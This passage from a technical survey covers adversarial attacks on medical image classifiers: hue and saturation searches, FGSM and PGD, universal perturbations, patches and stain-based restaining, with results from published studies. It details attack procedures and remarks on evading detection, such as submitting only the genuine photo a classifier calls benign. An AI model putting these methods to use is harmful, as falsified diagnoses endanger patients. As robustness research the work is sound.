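| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

A shift of 0.02 is about five steps out of 255, which few people would notice. A shift of 0.29 is about 75 steps and would turn the picture conspicuously red. It would also push many pixels of light skin to the maximum red value, which would weaken the attack somewhat because those pixels could not get any redder.

Lowering the malignant probability to just below the threshold of 0.5 may also not be enough, because a clinic could send every uncertain result, such as 0.45, to a dermatologist. To lower the melanoma's probability from 0.69 to a reassuring 0.10, the attacker would have to raise mean redness by 0.30, almost four times the shift needed to reach the threshold.

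Real networks have no single weight for redness, and their response can rise, fall and rise again as the tint grows stronger. An attacker who cannot inspect the model has to find a suitable colour shift by trial and error.

### Searching through hue and saturation

A general method for this search comes from Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They first convert the image from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position of a colour on the colour wheel, running from 0 at red through yellow, green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is the strength of the colour, from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version. Value is the largest of the three original numbers and serves as a measure of brightness. With the original numbers on a scale from 0 to 255,

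V = max(R, G, B) / 255 and S = (max(R, G, B) − min(R, G, B)) / max(R, G, B).

When red is the largest of the three and blue the smallest, as in most skin, the hue is

H = (G − B) / (6 × (R − B)).

The light-skin pixel of 200, 150 and 130 thus has a hue of 0.048, a saturation of 0.35 and a value of 0.78.

The attack adds one number, δH, to the hue of every pixel and another, δS, to the saturation of every pixel:

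H′ = (H + δH) mod 1, S′ = clip(S + δS, 0, 1), V′ = V.

The "mod 1" makes the hue wrap around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. Hosseini and Poovendran wanted a shift that changes the classifier's label with a small |δS|, because a large change in saturation makes a picture look garish or nearly grey. They did not limit the hue shift in this way.

This black-box attack searches at random for a suitable pair of numbers, δH and δS, and needs only the classifier's final label. On each trial, the program draws δH from the whole colour wheel and δS from a range that starts at zero and widens slowly, then checks the label. It stops at the first success or after 1,000 trials.

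Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on three networks using CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. The first network was an ordinary VGG16, the design that Nauta and colleagues later used for skin images. The second came from Madry and colleagues, who had made it harder to fool through adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples made against it. Those examples contained only small changes to individual pixels. The third was a VGG16 whose training included randomly colour-shifted pictures.

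| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Hardened against small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| Trained on colour-shifted pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the attack success rate on images that each network classified correctly before the attack. The paper's introduction gives the hardened network's accuracy as 8.6% instead of 8.4%. With either figure, hardening against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against large, smooth colour changes. Training on shifted colours helped much more, although Hosseini and Poovendran warn that such a network is probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

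The search often ended quickly. Its first trial, which picks a hue at random and leaves saturation alone, fooled the ordinary network more than 14% of the time. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, were harder and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on pictures that the network had classified correctly. On average, they could therefore produce about three of the nine wrong labels for each picture.

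The targeted figure is arguably more relevant to a classifier that only distinguishes melanoma from benign moles, because each image has only one possible wrong label. But classifying ten kinds of object is so different from classifying two kinds of skin lesion that neither percentage is much use for predicting results in medicine.

### Keeping the colours natural

A hue shift can produce images that no camera would produce. Adding 0.5 to the hue of the light-skin pixel gives 130, 180 and 200, which is pale blue. A shift of −0.03 gives 200, 137 and 130, which is only a pinker skin tone. The search accepts either shift if it changes the classifier's label.

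Even a small hue shift differs slightly from a change of lamp. White and grey pixels have no saturation, so shifting their hue has no visible effect. A white ruler beside the mole would stay white while the skin around it turned pink, whereas a warm lamp would tint both. A hue shift can also change perceived brightness, even though V stays constant. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same V and lie half a turn apart on the colour wheel, but yellow has a luminance of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blue has a luminance of 0.07. A hue shift can therefore alter the pattern of light and dark that people use to recognise shapes.

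Two later methods tried to make the colours more believable. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, objected that even small hue and saturation shifts can produce unnatural colours, because they ignore what the picture contains. ColorFool first uses another network to divide the picture into regions such as walls, curtains, sky and people. It then works in the Lab colour space, which separates lightness L from two colour coordinates, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). On trial n out of at most N, it changes the colour of each region as follows:

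(L, a, b) → (L, a + (n/N)·A, b + (n/N)·B),

where A and B are random numbers that differ from one region to another. The factor n/N keeps the early trials mild. For a wall or a curtain, A and B can take almost any value, since people accept walls and curtains of any colour. Grass and trees have to stay between green and yellow, and water and sky between green and blue. For a person, both numbers are zero, because people notice odd skin colours at once.

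That last rule would prevent the attack if applied literally to dermatology. A close-up of a mole is almost entirely skin, so a program that recognised it as part of a person would leave every pixel unchanged. The rule is too strict for a medical test, because real cameras and lamps change the recorded colour of skin.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes the second method, cAdv. It uses a colourisation network, which adds plausible colours to black-and-white photographs. The network takes as input the lightness of each pixel and a few colour hints, such as "this spot is red". The attacker keeps the original image's lightness, discards its colours and adjusts the hints until the classifier gives the recoloured image the chosen wrong label. Adjusting the hints efficiently requires white-box access.

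Bhattad and colleagues keep the result believable by avoiding large changes where the colour is predictable. They sort the picture into eight groups of similar colour and calculate how uncertain the colourisation network is about the colours in each group. The network is fairly certain about a road, which is nearly always grey, but less so about an umbrella, which could be almost any colour. They take 50 hints from the original picture, all in the more predictable groups, so the attack can make its larger changes to things like the umbrella.

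An early version without these restraints shows how strongly a classifier can rely on colour. It recoloured a grey road blue, and the network labelled the picture a tench, a fish, although a car was still visible. Blue is a common background colour in pictures of tench.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, cAdv produced the attacker's chosen label in 99.7 to 100% of attempts against three networks. Pictures made using one network succeeded against another only 18 to 31% of the time. Three earlier attacks did worse, with pictures made using one of these networks succeeding against the other two 5 to 17% of the time. The drop in cAdv's success rate between networks suggests that natural-looking colour attacks depend heavily on access to the target model or a very similar one.

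These three methods date from 2018 and 2019 and were tested on everyday photographs, with networks that newer designs have since surpassed. The percentages therefore don't apply to a skin classifier in use today, but the search procedure can still be used on one because it works with any model that accepts a colour image and returns a label.

### When colour is part of the diagnosis

Hosseini and Poovendran define a successful attack by two conditions:

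Ω(x′) = Ω(x) and F(x′) ≠ F(x),

where x′ is the altered image, F is the classifier and Ω is human vision. People must still see the same object, and the classifier must give a different label. The researchers justify the first condition with the shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name unfamiliar objects by their shape more than by their size or texture. They extend it to colour, which is reasonable for CIFAR10, because a blue frog is still a frog.

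This reasoning does not hold for moles, because their colour is diagnostic evidence. Half a turn of the colour wheel changes the brown mole pixel from the earlier example (90, 60, 50) to a dark blue (50, 80, 90). In a dermoscopy image, blue usually means that pigment lies deep in the skin, and a dermatologist may well find it alarming. Lowering the saturation instead makes browns, reds and blues look more alike, which can hide the variety of colours that would have prompted a biopsy. If a classifier's output changes after such an edit, the new output may match a dermatologist's reading of the altered image.

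The attack is still harmful, although the objection is right about what such an experiment shows. The edit doesn't change the patient's disease, so a missed melanoma is just as dangerous if the altered picture would have misled a doctor too. But if dermatologists would no longer suspect melanoma in the altered picture, the miss is explained by falsified evidence, and even a better classifier could not recover information the picture no longer contains.

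The direction of the colour shift can also show that the classifier is at fault in some cases. If a tint makes a melanoma look more alarming to dermatologists, for instance by making it bluer, and the classifier changes its answer to benign, the error can't be excused by saying that the signs of disease had faded.

Natural-looking colours are not enough to answer the objection. cAdv concentrates its changes where several colours would be plausible. Light brown, dark brown, red and blue can all occur inside a mole, and the differences between them help doctors make a diagnosis. A recoloured mole could therefore look natural but support a different diagnosis. Bhattad and colleagues asked paid online workers whether the altered pictures looked real. Such workers can spot an odd-looking umbrella, but they cannot tell whether a mole has lost a sign of melanoma.

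A cap on the change to each pixel does not help either, because it does not distinguish a uniform tint from a fading of the mole's dark parts. The limit that DeGrave and colleagues set by eye is better than none, but it depends on the opinion of people who knew about the change.

Photographs of the same lesion would give a more convincing limit on colour shifts. Researchers could photograph a few hundred lesions with different phones, cameras and lamps on the same day, and measure how much the colour balance differs between photographs of each lesion. An attack could then use only shifts within, say, the central 95% of those differences. The lesion does not change between two photographs taken minutes apart, so a diagnostic classifier has to tolerate shifts of this size in ordinary use.

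This limit needs one further check, because a poor lamp can hide a sign of disease without anyone intending it. Dermatologists who don't know which images have been altered should decide for each one whether to biopsy the lesion or reassure the patient. Some of them will give different answers to the same unaltered picture on different days, so the altered pictures pass if they change no more decisions than a second look at the originals does. With D for the dermatologists' decision, T for the shift and C for the range of shifts measured in clinics, the test becomes:

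T ∈ C, D(T(x)) = D(x) and F(T(x)) ≠ F(x).

The attack success rate would then be the percentage of originally detected melanomas for which some shift meets all three conditions. In the invented example, if mean redness varied by at most 0.05 between ordinary cameras, the largest allowed shift would lower the score by 0.5. With a probability threshold of 0.5, only melanomas with an initial probability between 0.50 and 0.62 would be at risk, so the example melanoma, at 0.69, would still be detected.

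This limit is meant to separate faults in the classifier from faults in the picture, but an attacker does not have to respect it. If a patient uses a phone app at home and no clinician sees the photograph, a larger and less plausible shift might also go unnoticed.

### How often ordinary changes flip a diagnosis

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examines how skin classifiers respond to image changes too ordinary to count as forgery. The researchers built several classifiers that separated melanomas from benign moles about as well as dermatologists did, each averaging the outputs of five networks. They then rotated the test pictures, flipped them horizontally, and changed their brightness and contrast, but did not alter hue or colour balance.

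At least one of these changes moved the answer across the threshold for 6.5 to 22% of the lesions, depending on the set of images. One set held 101 lesions from patients whose doctors had sent photographs to a dermatologist for a remote opinion. The threshold for that set was a melanoma probability of 20.9%, at which the classifier caught the same share of melanomas as the dermatologists. Sixteen of these lesions got inconsistent answers.

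Most probabilities barely changed, with a median change of 0.014 across three of the test sets. This suggests that many of the flipped lesions were already near the threshold. Individual lesions often flipped under several different colour changes, as expected if some images are easier to flip than others.

The flips happened even though the developers had rotated the training pictures and varied their brightness and contrast. Averaging the classifier's predictions over several altered copies of each test picture did not improve its AUROC. Young and colleagues suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many versions of a picture. They also note that the ISIC archive contains hand-picked images with adjusted colours, unlike the routine photographs in some of their test sets. A classifier trained mainly on such images may have been exposed to few of the colour casts that an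 attacker would exploit.

Sending uncertain cases to a doctor may give less protection than it seems to. In the set of 101 lesions, the classifier was right 77.2% of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90.7%. Versions trained with the option of giving no answer were no better than the ordinary ones at separating the cases they would get right from those they would get wrong.

The range of 6.5 to 22% is far below the 94% that Hosseini and Poovendran achieved with colour shifts on CIFAR10, but the two studies measured different things. Young and colleagues used a modest set of ordinary changes, whereas the CIFAR10 attack could try up to 1,000 colour shifts per picture, including unrealistic ones. The 6.5 to 22% range also combines false alarms with missed melanomas, so it is not the share of melanomas that an attacker could hide. Searching only clinically plausible tints would probably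 give a result closer to that range than to 94%, though a classifier that relies heavily on colour as a shortcut could do much worse.

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports that minor image changes, relatively inconspicuous to people, also affected networks that tell melanomas from moles. Three remedies reduced the effect without removing it, and they helped less on a natural test set than on an artificial one. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (2025) describes attacks that add random noise to skin images without any knowledge of the model, which lowered accuracy by up to 23.75%. These attacks add noise rather than a tint, but the result confirms that an attacker can degrade a skin classifier without inspecting it.

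Young and colleagues' most worrying result involved no image editing. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times, from different angles and with or without a dermoscope. The classifier gave inconsistent answers for 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph. Someone who controls the camera could therefore take several genuine photographs and submit only the one that the classifier calls benign. That photograph would have no altered pixels to find, and a dermatologist would see a real picture of the patient's mole.

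## Changing every pixel slightly: eye, chest and skin images

A gradient attack moves every colour value in a picture, or every brightness value in an X-ray, up or down by a tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. It doesn't need a feature that a person can name, such as a tint, calibration chart or camera angle. The altered picture usually looks identical to the original.

### One step and many steps

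Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty for wrong answers. A gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase that penalty. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Bortsova and colleagues write it as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y)).

Here x is the original image, x_adv the altered one and y the correct label. The network is f, its parameters are θ, and L is the penalty, usually the cross-entropy. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the penalty rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, and ε is the perturbation budget.

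Suppose the gradient for the light-skin pixel of 200, 150 and 130 is +0.003, −0.0004 and +0.00002, and ε is one step out of 255. The pixel becomes 201, 149 and 131. The blue value changes as much as the red one, although it affects the loss much less, because ε limits each value separately and leaving one unchanged would not let the attacker change another by more. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the last term instead of adding it.

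FGSM calculates its direction once, at the original image, and that direction becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip{x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ), y))}.

Here, i is the step number and α is the step size. The clip function keeps each value within ε of the original. Bortsova and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so without clipping a value could have changed by up to 0.2, or about 25 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

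### Why tiny changes add up

Take a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a small picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. If every value moves by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Changing every pixel by one step in 255 lowers the classifier's malignant probability for a melanoma from 0.95 to about 0.05, or from 2.94 to −2.96 in log-odds. Few people could see the change.

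The attack depends on the direction of each change. If all the weights had a size of exactly 0.01 and the values moved up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.015. Bortsova and colleagues confirmed this on real networks by shuffling each perturbation across the image, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. On photographs of the retina, with a budget of 0.02, FGSM lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version lowered it only to 0.85.

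The effects of a uniform tint can cancel out in the same way. If the weights for red are positive in half of the pixels and equally negative in the other half, making the whole picture redder does not change the score. Tints work on networks that respond to a colour in a consistent direction, but a gradient attack can also work on a network with no overall colour bias. A developer who removes every colour shortcut therefore still has to deal with gradient attacks.

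### Three classifiers that failed on every image

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three medical image classifiers and attacked them with PGD. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in dermoscopy images. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard network, pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet and then trained further on public medical images.

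The attack took 20 steps with a budget of 0.02 and always targeted the wrong one of the two labels. For the black-box test, the researchers made the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same design. They also tested adversarial patches, small pictures pasted over part of the image. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
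| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

With white-box access, PGD made the classifiers wrong on every image, with an average confidence of 100%. A clinic that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors. The black-box attack on dermoscopy was weaker, with a success rate of 62%. That figure includes images the classifier had already got wrong. If those all stayed wrong, the attack changed the answer on about 57% of the images the classifier had got right.

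In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also found that classifiers for melanoma, diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays were unreliable under attack.

PGD requires the attacker to have each image file before the classifier reads it, whereas a patch can be prepared once for any image. An algorithm adjusts the patch's colours to maximise the average log-probability of the label the attacker wants over many training images, positions, rotations and sizes. The change to each pixel is not capped, so the patch is plainly visible. On dermoscopy images, accuracy was 1.4% with the black-box patch and 37.9% with the black-box noise.

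As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted in patches made from the real images that the classifier had assigned most confidently to the target class. These did much less harm, so covering part of the picture explains only a little of the effect. The calibration charts in the ISIC archive also act as patches. They fooled the classifier less often than the optimised patches, but clinicians are used to seeing them and would question a garish patch beside a mole.

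### One perturbation for every image

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a faint perturbation that could be reused across images. Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it uses FGSM to find a small change that helps to fool the network, then adds that change to the running total, keeping the total within the budget. The final total is the universal perturbation.

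The researchers tested seven network designs on skin lesions of seven kinds, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays. For untargeted attacks on skin images, they capped the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation at 4% of an average image's norm, which works out at a typical change of about seven steps out of 255 per value. The targeted attacks used half that, and the retinal scans needed 6% for both kinds of attack. These are the results for Inception-v3, a design common in medical research:

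| Images | Outcome counted | Universal perturbation | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Any change of label | 92.2% | 14.1% |
| Skin | Labelled melanoma | 94.4% | 12.2% |
| Skin | Labelled ordinary mole | 93.3% | 65.6% |
| Retinal scans | Any change of label | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Retinal scans | Labelled normal | 84.1% | 25.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Any change of label | 81.7% | 2.4% |
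| Chest X-rays | Labelled normal | 96.1% | 52.8% |

In the rows for "any change of label", an attack counts as a success whenever the network's answer changes, even if the change corrects a mistake. The targeted rows count every image that ends up with the chosen label, including those that belonged there from the start. About two thirds of the test lesions were ordinary moles, which is why the figure for that label is already 65.6% under random noise. Under the attack it reached 93.3%, so even if all the ordinary moles kept their label, the network must also have called about 80% of the other lesions ordinary moles.

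The untargeted attack on skin images would often have failed to hide a cancer, because it pushed most lesions into two classes, one of which covers actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, conditions that also need treatment. On chest X-rays, two related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, each changed about half of their classifications, but VGG16 labelled most images pneumonia, which would have caused many false alarms, while VGG19 labelled most of them normal, which would have caused many missed infections.

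Universal perturbations transferred poorly between network architectures. Untargeted ones made on Inception-v3 changed the labels other networks gave to an average of about 45% of skin images, 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of retinal images. Targeted ones had almost no effect beyond the baseline. The usual algorithms for making these perturbations also require the model's parameters, and Koga and Takemoto (2021) studied an attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs.

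### What the surrogate has to share with the target

Black-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson's retina classifier to 0.01%, using a surrogate with the same design and ImageNet pre-training as the target. Knowing the target's parameters seems to give little further advantage in that case. Bortsova and colleagues varied design and pre-training separately to measure how much each similarity matters. They attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and patches of tissue slides, using FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.02, the largest that still looked subtle on all three. A network without pre-training starts from random parameters. The table gives the target's AUROC, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

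| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, target pre-trained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target from random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both from random start, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from random start, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
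| Both from random start, same design, separate training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both from random start, different designs, separate training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared pre-training made the retina classifier fail completely under attack, much as in Finlayson's experiment. Pre-training helped the attacker most on the type of image where it also most improved the classifier's performance. It raised the AUROC without an attack by 0.08 on retinal images, by 0.03 on chest X-rays and not at all on tissue images, where the attack worked better without pre-training. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs and so respond to similar patterns.

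The attack also weakened when the surrogate was trained on an equal number of separate images from the same collection. Halving the surrogate's share of the images raised the retina classifier's AUROC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75. A hospital's private archive probably differs more from public data than two random halves of one collection differ from each other, so an outsider's attack would probably weaken further.

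Refining the attack on the surrogate did not always help either. On retinal images, single-step FGSM transferred better than 20-step PGD, leaving the target model with an AUROC of 0.44 compared with 0.56, perhaps because the extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues also report that black-box perturbations became visible before they reached high success rates, and conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in this way. They tested no skin images, but many developers of skin classifiers use both ImageNet pre-training and the public ISIC archive, which are conditions that favour an attacker.

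### Attacks since 2025

The attacks tested from 2018 to 2021 made small changes across the whole image, and most of them needed the target classifier's gradients or a close copy of the classifier. More recently, researchers have tried to design attacks that need less knowledge of the target or that place the changes where they have more effect.

In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska ran noise attacks that required no gradients. They added uniform random noise, noise under a Gaussian mask, or noise confined to an anatomical region outlined by a segmentation model. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by as much as 50%. Random noise is a weak attack in theory. In Hirano's tests it barely affected the retinal and chest classifiers,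 but it changed 14.1% of the skin labels. Skin classifiers may be sensitive to noise, in which case a poor camera could cause some of the same errors.

In *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation*, Gu, Kong and colleagues (2025) alter the texture of chest X-rays and dermoscopy images instead of adding noise. They combine CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style into another, with AdvGAN, which learns to generate adversarial examples. They report better results than earlier attacks. But changing the texture, like changing the colour, may remove a real sign of disease.

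*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and another generates a perturbation inside the outline. The generator learns to fool a surrogate model and to disturb the regions that the surrogate relies on most, with a penalty for changing fine texture. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation in a single pass, without the repeated steps of PGD.

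On dermoscopy images with seven possible diagnoses, LatAtk attacks built on a surrogate classifier fooled a different target classifier in about 55% of attempts, compared with about 23% for PGD. But when the classifiers only had to separate benign from malignant lesions, LatAtk averaged 37% and PGD 34%. On retinal photographs, also sorted into two classes, LatAtk averaged 89%.

These rates should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues give the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and this tenfold difference could determine whether the change is visible. Their formula requires only that the surrogate classified the original image correctly, so images the target had already misclassified can count as successes. They measure concealment with a structural similarity index, which compares patterns of light and dark in two images but cannot establish that a dermatologist would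 still see a melanoma. This limitation matters especially for an attack that changes only the lesion.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had clinicians interpret the attacked images. They used a diffusion model to rebuild each X-ray from a slightly noisy version, guided by a short text prompt. They used the classifier's gradient to adjust how the model encoded the prompt, rather than adjusting the pixels. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack reduced the classifiers' AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56. The clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of these images, but for only 73.8% when the classifier had to recognise many diseases.

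Image-quality scores cannot replace this check. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of attacks, budgets, networks and image collections in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, and found almost no correlation between an attack's success and measures of visible distortion. However, they did not first train the networks on the medical images, so their success rates, many above 90%, do not measure how often an attack changed a diagnosis.

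### Compared with a uniform colour shift

A gradient attack requires far more knowledge than a tint. The attacker needs the target's parameters or a surrogate with similar pre-training and data, whereas finding a useful tint may take only a few trials or a published audit. If a phone app contains the whole network, the attacker may be able to extract the parameters from it. But the attacker still has to set exact pixel values in the file before the network reads it, which is difficult if the app accepts only pictures from its own camera.

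In return, the attacker gets a perturbation that is much harder to see. Most people cannot see a change of one or two steps out of 255, while the colour shifts in DeGrave's audit were visible and passed only as ordinary lighting. If a clinic keeps the original file, software can find either change immediately by comparing the two versions. Without the original, a clinician would see nothing suspicious in a picture with faint noise and could put a tint down to lighting.

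The tint survives later image processing better than conventional perturbations do. Pal and colleagues note that smoothing, compression and denoising can weaken the fine patterns in conventional perturbations. JPEG files, for example, often store one colour reading for each block of four pixels. If an attack raises the colour reading by 2 in two of those pixels and lowers it by 2 in the others, the average is unchanged and the perturbation disappears. A tint that raises all four by 2 also raises the average by 2, so it survives. An attacker can allow for compression and resizing when calculating the perturbation, but must first find out exactly how the system does them.

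Small pixel changes are even less likely to survive when someone photographs a screen or a print. The new picture has a different angle and scale, so the changes no longer line up with the pixels for which the attacker calculated them. They then resemble the shuffled perturbations that did little harm in Bortsova's control test. A tint needs no alignment, although the new lighting or the camera's automatic white balance may weaken or reverse it. An attacker who has access only to the camera must therefore use something broad enough to survive the optics, such as the transparent stickers in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*.

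## Tissue slides: stain colour and single-pixel changes

A thin slice of tissue is nearly colourless under a microscope, so almost all the colour in a pathology image comes from dyes added in the laboratory. The standard pair (H&E) is haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the remaining tissue pink. A scanner records the slide at high magnification, and software cuts the very large image into small tiles for a classifier.

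Some of this colour is evidence of disease. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *MorphGen*, list unusually dark nuclei among the signs of cancer, along with enlarged nuclei and irregular outlines. But a nucleus's darkness also depends on the laboratory's staining procedure, and a firmware update or a recalibrated camera can change the recorded colours too. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes PLISM, a public dataset that illustrates this variation. Its makers stained neighbouring slices of 46 types of human tissue with 13 versions of the H&E procedure and scanned them on seven machines, which gave 91 differently coloured images of nearly the same tissue.

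### How the amount of stain sets the colour

A stain absorbs part of the light that passes through it. If I₀ is the light entering the tissue and I the light leaving it, the optical density is

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀),

with separate values for red, green and blue. Clear glass has a density of 0, and a spot that lets a tenth of the light through has a density of 1. This scale is convenient because the densities of overlapping stains add up:

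OD = h · H + e · E.

H and E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin. Each is a set of three numbers that give how strongly one unit of the stain absorbs red, green and blue light. The amounts of the two stains at a pixel are h and e.

Roughly typical values are H = (0.56, 0.72, 0.41) and E = (0.22, 0.80, 0.56). A nucleus pixel with h = 0.6 and e = 0.2 then has a red density of 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.38, so its red value is 255 × 10^(−0.38) = 106. The table gives the red, green and blue values for this pixel, for a pixel in the surrounding pink tissue (h = 0.05, e = 0.3) and for clear glass.

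| Pixel | Original | 30% more haematoxylin | 30% less eosin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 106, 65, 112 | 84, 48, 94 | 110, 73, 121 |
| Surrounding tissue | 205, 135, 165 | 201, 132, 163 | 215, 159, 186 |
| Clear glass | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |

Extra haematoxylin darkens the nucleus by about 20 levels, barely changes the surrounding tissue and leaves the glass white, much as a longer bath in the dye would. A tint also changes the glass. For example, a scanner that recorded 10% less red would raise the red density by 0.05 in every pixel. The calculation is only approximate for real files, which rarely store light on a linear scale, but software can use it to restain a slide digitally by estimating h and e for each pixel, multiplying one of them by a constant and converting the result back to colours.

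A pathologist can allow for heavy staining by comparing suspicious nuclei with normal ones on the same slide, since both have taken up more dye. A classifier that receives one tile at a time may have no normal nuclei for comparison. Still, a large enough change could mislead the pathologist too, because paler nuclei look less like cancer.

### Models that recognise the hospital

Many recent pathology classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings reflect staining as well as disease, every classifier built on them can learn staining as a shortcut feature.

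De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 tiles showing five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

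Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. The lowest value the researchers discuss is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with 83%.

A model can encode which hospital a tile came from without this affecting a diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors. They used a classifier that gives a tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and checked where the neighbours that caused each wrong answer came from. Without any hospital effect, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the classifier was in effect matching hospitals, at least in the cases it got wrong.

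Later work has used a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index counts only the neighbours that separate the two influences:

index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but from another centre, and OS the number with another class but from the same centre. It runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, but none was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which also tested 20 models but used a different measure, ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks.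 Anyone can therefore look up which models are the most sensitive.

These scores reflect more than colour, because hospitals also differ in surgical technique and laboratory protocol. PLISM better isolates the effects of stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* tested seven foundation models on matching a tile with its counterpart among 256 candidates recorded under different conditions. The models picked the right tile 75 to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56 to 83% when the stain differed. The tissue may explain part of that gap, since the differently stained images show neighbouring slices that don't contain exactly the same cells. Further training on PLISM improved both results, though matching across stains remained harder.

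The same paper cites a study of identical slides scanned on different devices. The AUROC remained largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner, which can change the classification of patients near the threshold.

### From sensitivity to an attack

An attacker could in principle use the stain model to search for a harmful restaining. If the attacker multiplied h by one constant and e by another across the whole slide, they would have only two numbers to find, as in the hue and saturation search. Keeping both within the range found between laboratories would make each trial slide plausible.

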